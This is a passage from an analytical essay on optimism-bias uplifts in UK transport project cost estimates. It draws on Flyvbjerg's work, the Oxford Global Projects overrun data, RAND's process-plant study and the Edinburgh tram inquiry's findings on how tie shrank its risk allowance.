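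The first team's expected total stays at £11.5 million a mile, so the exception avoids double counting without assuming that the road will be cheaper than its predecessors. The test isn't perfect, since a road can also have a high cost per mile because it crosses a marsh, and may then need both the higher budget and the full uplift. If a team had found a safer and cheaper design, its low unit cost would also wrongly look like optimism.

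For projects past the approval stage, Flyvbjerg suggested that one way to lower the uplift was to cut it by the same percentage as the share of the budget spent. A £100 million road that starts with a 32 per cent uplift would keep 60 per cent of that uplift, or £19.2 million, once 40 per cent of the budget has been spent. This equals 32 per cent of the £60 million of work still to come, so the reduction does not depend on the remaining work having become safer.

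Flyvbjerg would have preferred real data on how uncertainty falls as a project goes on, but such data often didn't exist. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to judge how well the team has managed its risks. Almost the whole uplift would remain at contract award, because the project has spent very little on construction by then. Under the Green Book method, the uplift for a standard road should ideally have fallen to 3 per cent by that point.

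However, a project's share of budget spent can differ from its share of work finished. A project that has spent half its budget to build a third of the road would lose half its uplift just when it needed more. Flyvbjerg said planners must recalculate the uplift whenever the total budget changes, which would fix this if the team promptly admitted that the budget was no longer enough.

### Is the Treasury's case still a good one?

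HM Treasury had defended reductions by arguing that a fixed uplift counts known risks twice and gives teams no reason to manage them. With his exception, Flyvbjerg largely accepts the point about double counting. His answer on incentives is weaker, because if the uplift falls only after audits of finished projects, a team that manages its risks well gains nothing at the approval stage, though it helps to lower the uplift for other teams years later.

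This mattered because local authorities were competing for limited transport funding. An authority that paid for ground surveys would submit a more expensive bid than one that skipped them, even if the surveys later saved far more during construction.

Flyvbjerg had a different worry about incentives. Project teams tend to spend whatever money is available, so a generous uplift can weaken cost control. He recommended making local authorities pay part of any overrun where possible, requiring good risk assessments in the business case, and introducing independent appraisal with powers of enforcement. These measures would give authorities a reason to pay for ground surveys without anyone having to guess how much the surveys had reduced the uplift. But the government would have to enforce them, and an authority with little money may not be able to pay its share of an overrun.

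Another argument for reductions is that Mott MacDonald set the starting uplifts high. Other studies had found much smaller average overruns, including 12 per cent in the 1994–95 departmental returns and about 19 per cent in a set of 283 government projects. The firm chose its own higher figures out of prudence, expecting teams to bring them down by demonstrating good practice. Without reductions, those figures would overstate the costs of many ordinary projects. This is a good reason to let an uplift fall towards the averages in the other studies, but those averages don't support going as low as 3 or 4 per cent.

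Waiting for audits also posed a practical problem, because hardly anyone was doing them. Mott MacDonald found that the archives of finished projects tended to be disorganised and that teams had not carried out reviews after completion. It recommended audits at completion, one year later and five years later. Without them, Flyvbjerg's condition could keep uplifts high indefinitely, even if risk management had improved. But the lack of audits doesn't make the reductions any more accurate. HM Treasury could have allowed modest reductions at first and adjusted them as the results came in.

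### The Scottish compromise

Transport Scotland's *STAG Technical Database Section 13 Risk and Uncertainty* (2014) combines parts of both approaches. The team prices the risks on its list, adds them to the base cost, and applies the uplift to the total. In the agency's illustration, the risk assessment raises a base cost of £280,000 to £320,000, and the uplift applies to the £320,000. Transport Scotland does this because a team can be as optimistic about its risks as about its base cost.

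As the team learns more, Transport Scotland expects the risk-adjusted cost to rise on average and the uplift to fall. For example, if the £50 million bridge has £12 million of listed risks, keeping the original 66 per cent uplift would give a total of about £103 million, which would count many risks twice. An uplift of about 34 per cent would keep the total at the original £83 million. If the team used a lower uplift, it would be claiming that the bridge had become cheaper than the record suggests, and a reviewer could ask what it had done to lower the cost.

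The uplift is highest at the strategic outline case and falls at the outline and final business cases. Teams can also argue for less than the recommended figure by citing more certain costs, mitigation measures or independent reviews, as long as they justify and document the reduction for auditors. Transport Scotland reviews the proposed uplift and checks whether the risk assessment is comprehensive and realistic. But the practitioners who prepare the appraisal are ultimately responsible for setting the uplift, so a sceptical reviewer can comment on a reduction but not overrule it.

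## Do cost overruns shrink when a project is better prepared?

HM Treasury and Transport Scotland expect the uplift to fall from one business case to the next, because a team should know more about its project each time. If they are right, finished projects should have overrun their late estimates by much less than their early ones. On average they did, but the typical project seems to have overrun its last estimate by as much as its first.

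The figures come from Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the Department for Transport commissioned to update Flyvbjerg's 2004 work. The consultancy collected data on about 7,000 projects, including 5,303 IT projects, 977 roads and 355 railways. Only 423 were British. It compared each project's final cost with its base cost, after removing inflation and any contingency. The 2004 data covered only estimates from the full business case, and the new study added estimates from the strategic and outline cases.

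| Project type | Mean overrun: strategic / outline / full | Median overrun at all three stages | 80th percentile: strategic / outline / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 56 / 33 / 30% | 19% | 121 / 77 / 60% |
| Roads | 48 / 25 / 22% | 16% | 108 / 64 / 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55 / 32 / 28% | 20% | 123 / 79 / 62% |
| Buildings | 70 / 48 / 44% | 13% | 145 / 101 / 84% |
| IT | 69 / 50 / 42% | 0% | 111 / 60 / 50% |
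| Trains and other rolling stock | 61 / 38 / 35% | 30% | 125 / 81 / 64% |

For a railway with a base cost of £100 million, the P50 is £119 million at every business case stage. The P80 falls from £221 million at the strategic stage to £177 million and then £160 million. Going by these figures, preparation makes very large overruns less common or less extreme but has little effect on ordinary ones. The mean falls because it includes the large overruns, although the consultancy calculated the means without the most extreme 5 per cent of projects at each end.

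### Why would the typical overrun stay the same?

Oxford Global Projects had expected the median to fall. One of its three possible explanations for why it didn't is that much of the risk lies in construction and goes away only as contractors finish the work. If so, a team can't justify much of a reduction before it starts building, and Flyvbjerg's idea of cutting the uplift in line with the money spent looks better than scoring the team's precautions.

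Planners may also anchor, or stay close to the first figure anyone mentions. They may learn a lot about a railway between the strategic and full business cases and still adjust the estimate only slightly. A reviewer who saw two years of surveys and an almost unchanged base cost would then have a reason not to reduce the uplift.

The third explanation is changes in scope, or what the project is supposed to build. Large scope changes are a major cause of overruns, but most projects don't have one, so they increase the largest overruns without changing the median. By the full business case, planners have already included some of these changes in the estimate. Suppose a railway has a strategic estimate of £100 million and eventually costs £221 million. If planners add two stations before the full business case and raise the estimate to £138 million, the overrun falls from 121 to 60 per cent,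 even though the government still pays £221 million.

The department asked four academics to check the study. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) saw no reason to doubt the explanations based on construction risk and anchoring. They added that very large problems would probably overcome the anchoring early, which would explain why only the extremes improve. They also recommended sending any project whose scope changes significantly back to the strategic stage for a new approval and a new base cost. If departments did this consistently, the uplifts would no longer have to cover major changes of scope and could be smaller for everyone.

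The reviewers also thought that appraisal should use the mean, so the constant median mattered little. A department with a large portfolio can expect its overruns to average out near the mean, so an allowance based on the median would leave it short of money. That is a fair point about budgeting, but whether a team has earned a reduction depends heavily on whether better preparation helps most projects or only a few.

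### One adjustment for almost every project type?

The differences between the stages are suspiciously regular. This table shows how many percentage points higher the 80th percentile is when the starting point is an earlier estimate instead of the full business case.

| Project type | Outline business case | Strategic outline case |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | +17 | +61 |
| Roads | +17 | +61 |
| Bridges and tunnels | +17 | +61 |
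| Buildings | +17 | +61 |
| Rolling stock | +17 | +61 |
| IT | +10 | +61 |
| Land and property | +51 | +105 |

The consultancy's separate figures for British projects show the same pattern. The increases are 17 and 61 points for roads, buildings, IT, and bridges and tunnels, and 17 and 62 for rail. The 80th percentile for only six British bridges and tunnels rises by exactly as much as that for 977 roads from around the world. The pattern for delays is similar. For every type except IT, the 80th percentile for delay is 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and 12 points higher at the strategic stage. It is odd that delays are smaller for the strategic estimates, made when teams knew least, than for the outline ones.

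Separate measurements would rarely agree this closely. The analysts most likely calculated one set of differences between stages and added it to the full business case figures for nearly every project type. The differences might have come from the government's portfolio of major projects, where the consultancy had also found that the typical estimate barely changed between approvals. Oxford Global Projects doesn't explain the pattern. It gives one sample size for each project type and doesn't break it down by stage, so it is unclear how many of the 355 railways had a recorded strategic estimate.

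De Reyck and colleagues noticed something similar in the study's spreadsheet. Two of the outline figures for roads were formulas that used the full business case figures, and some values for different stages matched to 13 decimal places. They asked whether this was intentional. They couldn't rerun the analysis because the project data were confidential, but they judged the work rigorous on the whole.

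If only a few projects had early estimates, combining them was reasonable. But then the constant median is probably one finding repeated down the column, and the three explanations may explain less than they appear to. The figures also can't show whether preparation helps railways more than it helps buildings, which anyone setting separate uplifts for each type would need to know.

### Did the old uplifts fall too fast?

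The reviewers compared the new averages with the uplifts that the department was using at the time.

| Project type | Strategic: old uplift / measured mean | Outline: old uplift / measured mean | Full: old uplift / measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44 / 48% | 15 / 25% | 3 / 22% |
| Rail | 66 / 56% | 18 / 33% | 4 / 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 66 / 55% | 23 / 32% | 6 / 28% |

The strategic uplifts were about right, or a little high. Those for the full business case look far too low, since a £100 million road would have had a £3 million allowance against an average overrun of £22 million.

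However, the two sets of percentages start from different costs. Oxford Global Projects measured overruns from the base cost. The department had told teams to apply its uplifts to the average result of their QRA where they had one, so much of the allowance for risk was already in the estimate. For roads at the full business case, the old figure of 3 per cent and the new figure of 22 per cent agree if the QRA added about 18 per cent to the base cost (1.18 × 1.03 is about 1.22). For the old and new figures to agree elsewhere, the QRA would have had to add 25 per cent for rail and 21 per cent for bridges and tunnels.

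Those are plausible amounts, but the old system depended on teams identifying that much risk. If a road team's QRA added only 5 per cent, the total allowance came to about 8 per cent, well short of the measured average overrun of 22 per cent. The road uplift fell from 44 to 3 per cent partly because some of the allowance had moved to the team's own list of risks, so the fall overstated how much safer the estimates had become. Over the same stages, the measured average overrun fell by about half, from 48 to 22 per cent.

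This caveat does little to support HM Treasury's lower bound of 3 per cent for a standard road, because officials apply that bound to the base cost. Roads overran their base cost by 22 per cent on average, and British roads by 20 per cent, even when measured from the full business case, shortly before contract award. Some well-run projects must have done better, but a team that wants an uplift of 3 per cent has to show that its project is like them, not just that it has reached the full business case.

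### What did smaller rail projects show?

Three of the four reviewers had studied rail projects for the department in 2015, and their results partly disagree with the later ones. *Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, analysed 2,050 projects at Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks and signals. Three-quarters were renewals of existing equipment, and half of all projects cost less than £509,000. The study recommended an uplift of 64 per cent for the first two stages of development, 18 per cent once the team had selected an option, 9 per cent once it had developed that option, and 4 per cent once it had a detailed design.

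These figures are weaker evidence that preparation works than they appear to be. The 64 per cent applies to the base cost, while the later figures apply to the average result of a QRA, so the biggest drop coincides with a change in what the team is uplifting. The fall from 18 to 4 per cent is measured on the same basis throughout, and it does suggest that estimates improve as the design does. However, most of the projects had an estimate recorded at only one stage, and just one had an estimate at all five, so the comparison is mostly between some projects at an early stage and different projects at a later one.

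The early figures also depend on an assumption about risk allowances. Each estimate in Network Rail's records included an allowance, but the records did not show how large it was. To calculate the base cost, the researchers assumed that teams had followed company guidelines and added 60 per cent at the first stage and 40 per cent at the second.

When the reviewers returned to these data in 2021, they found median overruns of 40 and 60 per cent at the two earliest stages and around zero at the other three. They concluded that the median should change between the strategic and outline business cases, contrary to what Oxford Global Projects had found, and suggested further investigation. But 40 and 60 per cent are exactly the allowances assumed in the 2015 study. If a typical project spent about what Network Rail had allowed for it, the calculation would give that assumed allowance as the median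 overrun. The older data are therefore weak evidence against a constant median.

This assumption is unnecessary for the estimates that Network Rail actually recorded, which included the allowances. Final costs exceeded these estimates by an average of 3 per cent at the first stage and by 17, 18, 9 and 4 per cent at the next four. A rough standard allowance at the start was therefore about as accurate on average as a detailed risk assessment at the end. The early estimates may look more accurate than they were, since more than a quarter of the projects finished at exactly the cost forecast at the first stage. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that teams had spent the allowance because it was there, or had cut the scope to stay within it, either of which would remove the overrun without better preparation.

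The researchers wanted proper risk assessments to eventually replace uplifts in the later stages, once estimators had learned to allow for a wider range of costs. They found that existing assessments still left a small average overrun. Overruns also varied with complexity. Projects run by a consortium overran their recorded estimates by 12 per cent on average, while simpler projects had no average overrun, so a single uplift for each stage was too high for some projects and too low for others.

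Their work was at least an attempt to measure the middle stages of development. The department's previous rail uplifts were 66, 50, 40, 18 and 6 per cent at successive stages, but only the first and last came from Mott MacDonald's data, and the rest were extrapolated. The Halcrow Group, a consultancy, had done much the same for two of the four stages in its 2009 rail study. A smooth decline in an official table is therefore poor evidence that anyone has observed overruns declining smoothly.

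Oxford Global Projects recommended keeping the 2015 results for rail maintenance and enhancement work with a base cost below £7 million, and using its own figures for new railways. That seems sensible, because replacing signals is very different from building a new line.

### The uplifts since 2021

The department adopted the new figures in July 2021. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), its instructions for estimating the cost of transport projects, sets these uplifts in the edition of May 2024:

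| Project type | Strategic | Outline | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Rolling stock | 61% | 38% | 35% |

The road uplifts are lower than the worldwide averages because they come from British roads. For every project type except land and property, the uplift at the full business case is more than 40 per cent of the starting uplift. Under the old figures, it was less than a tenth for roads.

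The department also changed what the uplift applies to. Teams now add it to the base cost and treat the QRA as a separate estimate of the total. In the department's worked example, a local road at the outline stage has a base cost of £24.6 million. The QRA gives a total of £29.1 million, while adding the 23 per cent uplift to the base cost gives about £30.3 million. The team uses the higher figure because its list of risks can't include problems nobody has thought of.

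For a careful team, the new rule changes less than the jump from 3 to 20 per cent suggests. If the same road reaches the full business case with the same base cost and QRA, the old rule would add 3 per cent to the £29.1 million total of the two, giving £30.0 million. The new rule adds 20 per cent to the £24.6 million base cost alone, giving £29.5 million. A team whose QRA added only 5 per cent would have had a total of £26.6 million under the old rule but now also has £29.5 million, so listing fewer risks no longer lowers the uplifted estimate.

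A team may still report its QRA estimate instead of the uplifted one if it can justify the difference between them, but the department expects that teams will usually report the uplifted estimate.

A team can also argue for a smaller uplift. According to the Department for Transport, a team might justify one with a risk assessment that draws on a large database of similar projects, an extra allowance for unquantifiable risks, and checks such as independent experts verifying the cost estimate. The business case must contain the evidence, and the department decides which uplift to use when it makes funding decisions. This approach is closer to what Flyvbjerg asked for than the Green Book's scoring table is, because the database brings in results from other projects. It is also stricter than the Scottish arrangement, which lets the people preparing the appraisal make the final choice.

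The rule is unclear about how far an uplift can be reduced. The department says it doesn't generally expect an uplift below the figure for the next stage without justifiable evidence, which would let a road at the strategic stage go down to 23 per cent. But in the department's example, such a road should not go below 46 per cent, the figure for its current stage. On a £100 million road, the two readings differ by £23 million.

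Under both the old and new rules, a road team gets the lower uplift when it reaches the next business case, whether it has prepared carefully or just well enough to pass. Business case data can show how overruns differ between early and late estimates, but not whether the better prepared of two projects at the same stage will overrun less.

### Comparing plants at the same stage

Merrow, Phillips and Myers, of the American research organisation RAND, came closer to measuring preparation itself in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). They collected from 34 companies about 400 pieces of information on each of 44 plants in the United States and Canada. Most of the plants used some new technology to process chemicals, oil or minerals. The cost analysis covered the 40 plants with good enough records.

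The researchers studied cost growth, the amount by which a plant's actual cost exceeded an earlier estimate. They first removed the effects of inflation, changes of scope, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Suppose an estimator prices equipment at $5 million and adds 10 per cent for inflation, making $5.5 million. If its price then jumps to $7 million, the extra $1.5 million doesn't count as cost growth. If the company discovers that the equipment can't do the job and has to buy something more expensive, the extra cost does count. This measure is narrower than Mott MacDonald's, which included the effects of the economy and legislation, and it concentrates on problems that better preparation might have caught.

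They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with cost growth when the others stay the same. Three factors explained most of the differences between estimates and actual costs:

- how far the plant's technology departed from that of earlier plants
- how well the company had defined the project and its site
- how complex the plant was

Inflation, regulation, changes of scope and bad luck turned out not to be the main causes, though many people in the industry blamed them. An earlier RAND report, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), had also found poor definition to be a main source of error in every type of system it examined.

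The second factor bears most directly on the Green Book rule. Some parts of a project's definition, such as how much of the engineering is finished, depend on its stage. But the company can largely choose how closely to study the site and how many items to include in the estimate. Suppose two companies are planning similar plants with the same amount of new equipment, and both have reached the preliminary estimate. One has surveyed its site, and the other has assumed a typical one. An uplift based on stage would be the same for both, but RAND's results imply that the second company's estimate is likely to grow more.

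Merrow and colleagues suggested several reasons for this. Estimators leave out items that nobody has told them about. Vague plans also leave room for optimism, because an estimator with several possible assumptions may choose a cheap one. An imaginary site also tends to be cheaper than any real one, which they called the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome".

RAND's evidence supports reductions better than Mott MacDonald's interviews do, because RAND compared plants with different amounts of preparation. It is most relevant to two of the Green Book's contributory factors, inadequate business case and poor project intelligence, which together account for 44 per cent of the uplift for an unusual civil engineering project. It doesn't confirm that 44 per cent is the right share, because RAND measured project definition differently and studied a different kind of project.

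The result for new technology gives a team less support for reducing its uplift. The researchers argued that some problems with a new process remain unidentified however thorough the analysis, and that luck plays a part whenever a very innovative project goes smoothly. The Green Book table lets a team count the risk from "degree of innovation" as fully mitigated. A team could justify this by switching to proven equipment, but it seems much harder to justify by studying the new equipment for longer.

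RAND's results also concern the accuracy of estimates, and a more accurate estimate doesn't make a plant cheaper. Suppose a company estimates a poorly defined plant at $100 million and it costs $150 million. With better preparation, the company might have estimated $135 million. Cost growth would have been 11 per cent instead of 50, so a smaller uplift would have been right, but the plant would still have cost $150 million. RAND's results therefore support the 2003 version of the Green Book rule, which rewarded better knowledge, more than the 2026 version, which rewards preventing risks.

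Defining a project well is also expensive. A full engineering design could cost 10 per cent or more of the capital cost, and a company that paid for one had normally, in effect, already decided to build. Companies therefore tended to get their most reliable estimates too late to inform that decision.

### Do better-run companies simply score higher?

Some companies in the RAND study had long project-definition checklists covering the site, the regulations and the preliminary drawings, and enforced them strictly, while others had almost no definition stage. A company that enforces a checklist probably also supervises its contractors carefully, so its plants' costs might have stayed closer to the estimates even without the checklist.

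Merrow and colleagues collected some information about management, but the relationships were too weak for them to estimate its effect. Management may still have had an effect, since 40 plants is a small sample for separating several influences. The best way to remove differences in management would have been to compare a well-defined plant with a badly defined one from the same company, but 34 companies supplied the 44 plants, so there was little chance to do this. The sample probably also leaves out some of the worst-organised firms, since a few firms declined to take part because their records were incomplete.

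In Oxford Global Projects' data, transport projects with longer planned durations had larger overruns, rising from 13 per cent for three-year projects to 30 per cent for ten-year ones. The trend was no longer statistically significant once the analysts took account of project type. A link between definition and cost growth could weaken in the same way if someone took account of the company.

A comparison from Australia has similar problems. Oxford Global Projects describes a 2009 study by Liu and Napier of 11 projects at Sydney Water, which had priced each part of the work separately using the results of earlier projects. These projects cost 3.5 per cent less than the contract award figure on average, while 30 construction projects with conventional estimates cost 5.2 per cent more. The Sydney Water results also varied less. But the two groups did different kinds of work, and the award figure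 included contingency, so a more generous contingency could have produced the Sydney Water result without any saving.

Engineers have since turned project definition into a formal score. The best-known version is the Project Definition Rating Index, developed by the Construction Industry Institute in Texas. Before detailed design begins, a team rates how completely it has defined each item on a long list, and the weighted ratings are added up. This is more demanding than the Green Book's mitigation factors, because the ratings cover specific items such as drawings and site information, and different teams can use the same list. But if projects with good scores finish closer to their budgets, this could still be because well-run companies produce both. Scores filled in after a project has finished are even less reliable, because the people rating it already know how it went.

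Someone who only wants to predict overruns doesn't much need to know why a good score goes with smaller ones, because the score is useful even if it only identifies a competent company. The reason matters far more when a good score reduces the uplift, because a badly run company can then benefit from completing the checklist without getting any better at building things. Testing whether preparation itself reduces overruns would require scores recorded before construction began for several projects by the same organisation, along with each project's final cost. Departments that have used the Green Book's scoring table should have such scores in their old business cases.

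## Have projects earned their reductions or gamed them?

A public inquiry did re-examine the old business cases for one project, the Edinburgh tram. The City of Edinburgh Council planned a line from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven, and set up a company called tie to deliver it. tie chose a low starting uplift, cut it by almost half, and then dropped it. The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put its cost overrun at 52 per cent after inflation.

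Lord Hardie, who chaired the inquiry, published his findings in 2023. He could compare tie's business cases with its internal emails and question the people involved, so the record is very detailed. But governments rarely hold inquiries into projects that finish on budget, so we can't estimate from Edinburgh how often reductions go wrong.

### From 44 per cent to nothing

In a draft business case of May 2005, tie classed the tram as standard civil engineering, which gave it a starting uplift of 44 per cent, based on three road schemes in Mott MacDonald's study. Flyvbjerg and Budzier thought the tram belonged in the non-standard class, with a starting uplift of 66 per cent. tie argued that the study's non-standard projects didn't reflect Britain's 40 years of experience with light rail, and said it had taken advice from Mott MacDonald.

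tie could also have used Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport, whose P80 uplift for rail was 57 per cent, based on 46 projects. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, tie's risk manager, Mr Bourke, had reviewed that guidance. He noted that it required firm empirical evidence for any reduction, while the Treasury's earlier guidance did not. tie used the earlier guidance.

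The choice of uplift decided whether the tram looked affordable. For every £100 million of base cost, tie had £154 million of funding. It needed £144 million with the uplift it chose, £157 million with the Department for Transport's, and £166 million with the one for non-standard projects. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the opinion of Flyvbjerg, who was not a neutral judge of the choice. He had co-written the guidance that tie passed over, and he told the inquiry that he was involved in a business that compiles such data.

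tie then cut the 44 per cent to 24 per cent, removing almost half of the uplift. It didn't claim to have mitigated individual risks. Its reason was that it had made "progress to varying degrees" in managing all 237 risks on its list. The person responsible for each risk judged how far they had dealt with it, and tie averaged these scores across each area of risk. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2019) that this kind of scoring was a "wide open door" for the optimism that the uplift was meant to remove.

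The engineering consultancy Arup warned in 2004 that averaging the mitigation factors had probably made the uplift too low. Suppose one area contains nine small risks worth £100,000 each and one large risk worth £9.1 million. A team that fully mitigates the small risks and ignores the large one gets an average score of 0.9. The formula removes 90 per cent of that area's allowance, although 91 per cent of the risk remains.

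About 10 of the remaining 24 percentage points were for risks on tie's own list, which left about 14 for everything else. tie seems to have needed some outside pressure to allow even this much. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 13*, officials at Transport Scotland requested extra contingency for optimism bias, which raised the estimate for the airport to Newhaven line by 13 per cent, from £429 million to £484 million.

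By late 2006 tie had dropped the uplift and relied instead on the P90 from its QRA. It claimed that this was more cautious than the official method, which by then took the average result of the QRA and added 6 per cent to the risk-adjusted cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked the claim using tie's figures from December 2007, which covered the Newhaven line and a planned branch to Granton.

| Step | £ million |
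|---|---|
| Total estimate for both lines | 580.0 |
| Less tie's P90 risk allowance | 51.6 |
| Base cost | 528.4 |
| Plus the average result of the QRA | 38.6 |
| Risk-adjusted cost | 567.0 |
| Uplift of 6 per cent on that cost | 34.0 |
| Allowance under the official method (38.6 + 34.0) | 72.6 |

tie's allowance was £21 million lower than the one it claimed to exceed. The claim fails even if the tram counts as standard civil engineering, for which the late-stage uplift was 3 per cent. That would have added £17.0 million to the average QRA result, for a total of £55.6 million.

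However, following the official method would not have helped much. It would have given an allowance of £72.6 million, only 14 per cent of the base cost. Even Flyvbjerg's P50 uplift for rail, 40 per cent, would have given £211 million. tie's allowance was £160 million below the P50 figure, and £139 million of that gap came from the official method's low late-stage uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier criticised this uplift, 6 per cent, as too low and unsupported by the data.

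The P90 label made tie's allowance look much safer than it was. tie thought it had a 90 per cent chance of staying within an allowance of 15 per cent of construction costs. In the 2004 data, the P90 for rail was an overrun of about 70 per cent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also had data on 63 light rail projects. Their median overrun was 25 per cent, and 23 per cent of them overran by more than the Edinburgh tram did. The tram's outcome was bad but not very unusual, yet it was extremely unlikely under tie's model.

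Meanwhile the total estimate for the Newhaven line hardly moved:

| Date | Total | Allowance for risk and optimism | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484m | about £94m | about £390m |
| 2006 | £500m | about £54m | about £446m |
| December 2007 | £498m | £49m | £449m |
| April 2008 | £508m | £32m | £476m |
| May 2008 | £512m | £31m | £481m |

(The first two rows assume that tie's percentages were shares of the base cost.) Costs other than the allowance rose by about £91 million in three years, but the total rose by only £28 million because the allowance kept shrinking. Moving money from the allowance to the contract price is legitimate only if the contractor has taken on the risk in return.

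### Credit for plans that fell through

tie expected almost no optimism bias by the time it awarded the contract, mainly because of how it planned to buy the work. The designers would finish before the builder set a price. Another contractor would move the pipes and cables under the streets before the builder arrived. tie would then transfer the design contract to the builder, who would become responsible for any problems with the design.

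Lord Hardie considered this a sensible response to the difficulties of earlier British tram schemes. But Mott MacDonald's table, which tie was using, didn't support such a large reduction. For non-standard civil engineering, procurement accounted for only 2 per cent of the uplift in the table, and the lower bound was 6 per cent even for a well-managed project.

tie didn't carry out the plan. When it signed the construction contract in May 2008, the design was incomplete and the work on pipes and cables was behind schedule. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* records that in 2011 there were still 302 pipes, cables and similar items in the way along 700 metres of Shandwick Place, where the contractor had supposedly finished. The contract price depended on a list of assumptions, some of which both sides knew to be false, and the builder could claim more money whenever one of them failed.

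tie had taken credit for the plan in 2005, and it kept the credit after the plan had failed. In December 2007 it allowed about £11.5 million for the risk of moving the pipes and cables. It cut this to £8.5 million in early 2008, and that work then overran by roughly £50 million.

The Green Book's scoring method has no step for withdrawing a reduction, but Lord Hardie recommended one for future light rail projects. He said that if a business case assumes the design or utility work will be complete before the contract, the promoter should delay the contract until it is, or get a new business case approved. A reduction would then depend on results, so teams would be less tempted to claim one for work they might not finish.

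### Optimism or deceit?

Mr Bourke told the inquiry that the allowance for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system" and would have alarmed funders. He said the classification had come out of discussions with Transport Scotland, and named an official there, who denied any input. The final business case also stated that tie had consulted Transport Scotland and determined that no uplift was necessary. Lord Hardie found no record that Transport Scotland had approved this, and concluded that the business case was misleading.

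He was more cautious about why tie had dropped the uplift. He had the impression that tie didn't want an allowance for optimism bias because it would raise the estimated cost. But he accepted that the guidance was imperfect, and that a natural reading of it could lead people to make inappropriate reductions.

Lord Hardie had much firmer evidence about what tie did to its risk allowance in 2008. By February, negotiations had added a net £18.65 million to the cost. The company's finance director sent the new risk manager, Mr Hamill, a spreadsheet that cut the allowance from just under £49 million to £30.3 million, so the total did not change. Most of the cut came from setting the risk of procurement problems to zero, three months before anyone signed the contract. Mr Hamill replied that he was worried tie was reducing the allowance when the risk had not gone away. Lord Hardie thought the real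 purpose of the cut was to make the price appear within budget.

Around the same time, tie switched from a P90 to a P80, which lowered the calculated risk from £31 million to £28 million. A P80 would have been acceptable from the start. But Lord Hardie found no record that tie had explained the change to the council, and he did not accept the finance director's assurance that officials knew.

Days after tie signed the contract in May, Mr Hamill's superiors told him to take out another £1.3 million. His model linked all the risks, so he couldn't change one without changing the rest. He typed fixed numbers over the formulas and emailed senior colleagues that he had "pockled" (a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty) the spreadsheet. He added that this would help get the result past the council's officials, as "I doubt they will notice what I have done". None of the senior colleagues objected.

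Lord Hardie acknowledged that these sums were tiny compared with the final overrun. He cared more about the attitude they revealed, because staff willing to mislead the council over £1.3 million could also mislead it over larger matters.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier, however, judged that tie's approach to estimates, risk and optimism bias was generally similar to that of comparable projects at the time. This included a risk register, a risk manager, a computer simulation and outside reviews. Their judgement doesn't excuse the altered spreadsheet, but it undermines the case for reducing the uplift, because tie needed to show that it managed its risks better than the average team.

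### Ways to overstate a reduction

The Edinburgh files contain at least five ways to make an allowance smaller without making the project safer.

| Method | What happened at Edinburgh | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an easier project type | tie started at 44 per cent instead of 66 per cent | A promoter whose funding is limited |
| Score your own work generously | The people responsible for the risks chose the scores, and tie averaged them | Staff whose work looks better, and the promoter |
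| Treat plans as results | tie took credit for finished designs and cleared streets that it didn't have | Managers who devised the plan, since the credit arrives before the work |
| Replace the uplift with your own risk model | tie used the P90 from its QRA | The project team, which supplies the numbers |
| Use the allowance to absorb price rises | tie cut the allowance as the contract price rose | Negotiators who don't want to ask for more money, and the contractor |

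For each £100 million of base cost, the choice of project type took £22 million off the estimate, and the scores took off another £20 million. Replacing the uplift with the 2006 risk allowance removed about £12 million more. HM Treasury requires independently verified evidence when a team lowers its uplift, but tie's choice of project type, the largest of these steps, lowered the starting point instead and so did not count as a reduction. The choice of type should also be the easiest step for an outsider to check, because it takes little expertise to tell a tram project from a road project.

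The people who made these choices would not have to pay for an overrun. The council bore that whole risk, and it had no effective remedy against tie because it owned and funded the company. The tram was tie's only remaining project, and tie feared that a delay in signing the contract would lose it the Scottish government's grant. Losing the grant would almost certainly have ended the project. Lord Hardie found no factual basis for this fear, but it gave tie a strong reason to keep the estimate within the budget.

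### Why didn't the reviewers stop it?

HM Treasury suggests using a Gateway Review to verify a reduction, and the tram had several reviews of this kind. The Office of Government Commerce, then part of HM Treasury, set the rules for them. The reviewers rated the project red in May 2006, amber that September and green in October 2007, two months before the council approved it. They described tie's procedures for monitoring risk as "impressive".

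In October 2007 the same team spent three days on a separate review of the risks to the council and endorsed tie's £49 million allowance at the 90 per cent level. In the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 23*, Mr Heath, one of the reviewers, explains that the team had satisfied itself that tie had followed the correct procedures but could not confirm that the figure was correct or sufficient. But the council took the endorsement as reassurance about the amount.

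The reviewers relied mostly on interviews and had no time to check what tie told them. They assumed the construction contract would have a fixed price. Mr Heath didn't think anyone had told them that the work on pipes and cables would finish about six months later than planned. He first saw the contract's pricing schedule at the inquiry, and was surprised by a clause acknowledging that some of the factual statements behind the price were untrue.

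The reviews also came too early. After October 2007, tie and the builder spent months negotiating who would pay for design changes, and nobody commissioned another review before they signed the contract. The council's finance director was worried about risk in May 2008 but was reassured by reviews that predated the draft contract.

In September 2007 council staff wanted the consultancy Turner & Townsend to examine and quantify the council's risks, but tie vigorously opposed this and persuaded the council's directors to use the Gateway team instead. Mr Heath agreed that the consultants would probably have gone into much more detail than the Gateway team.

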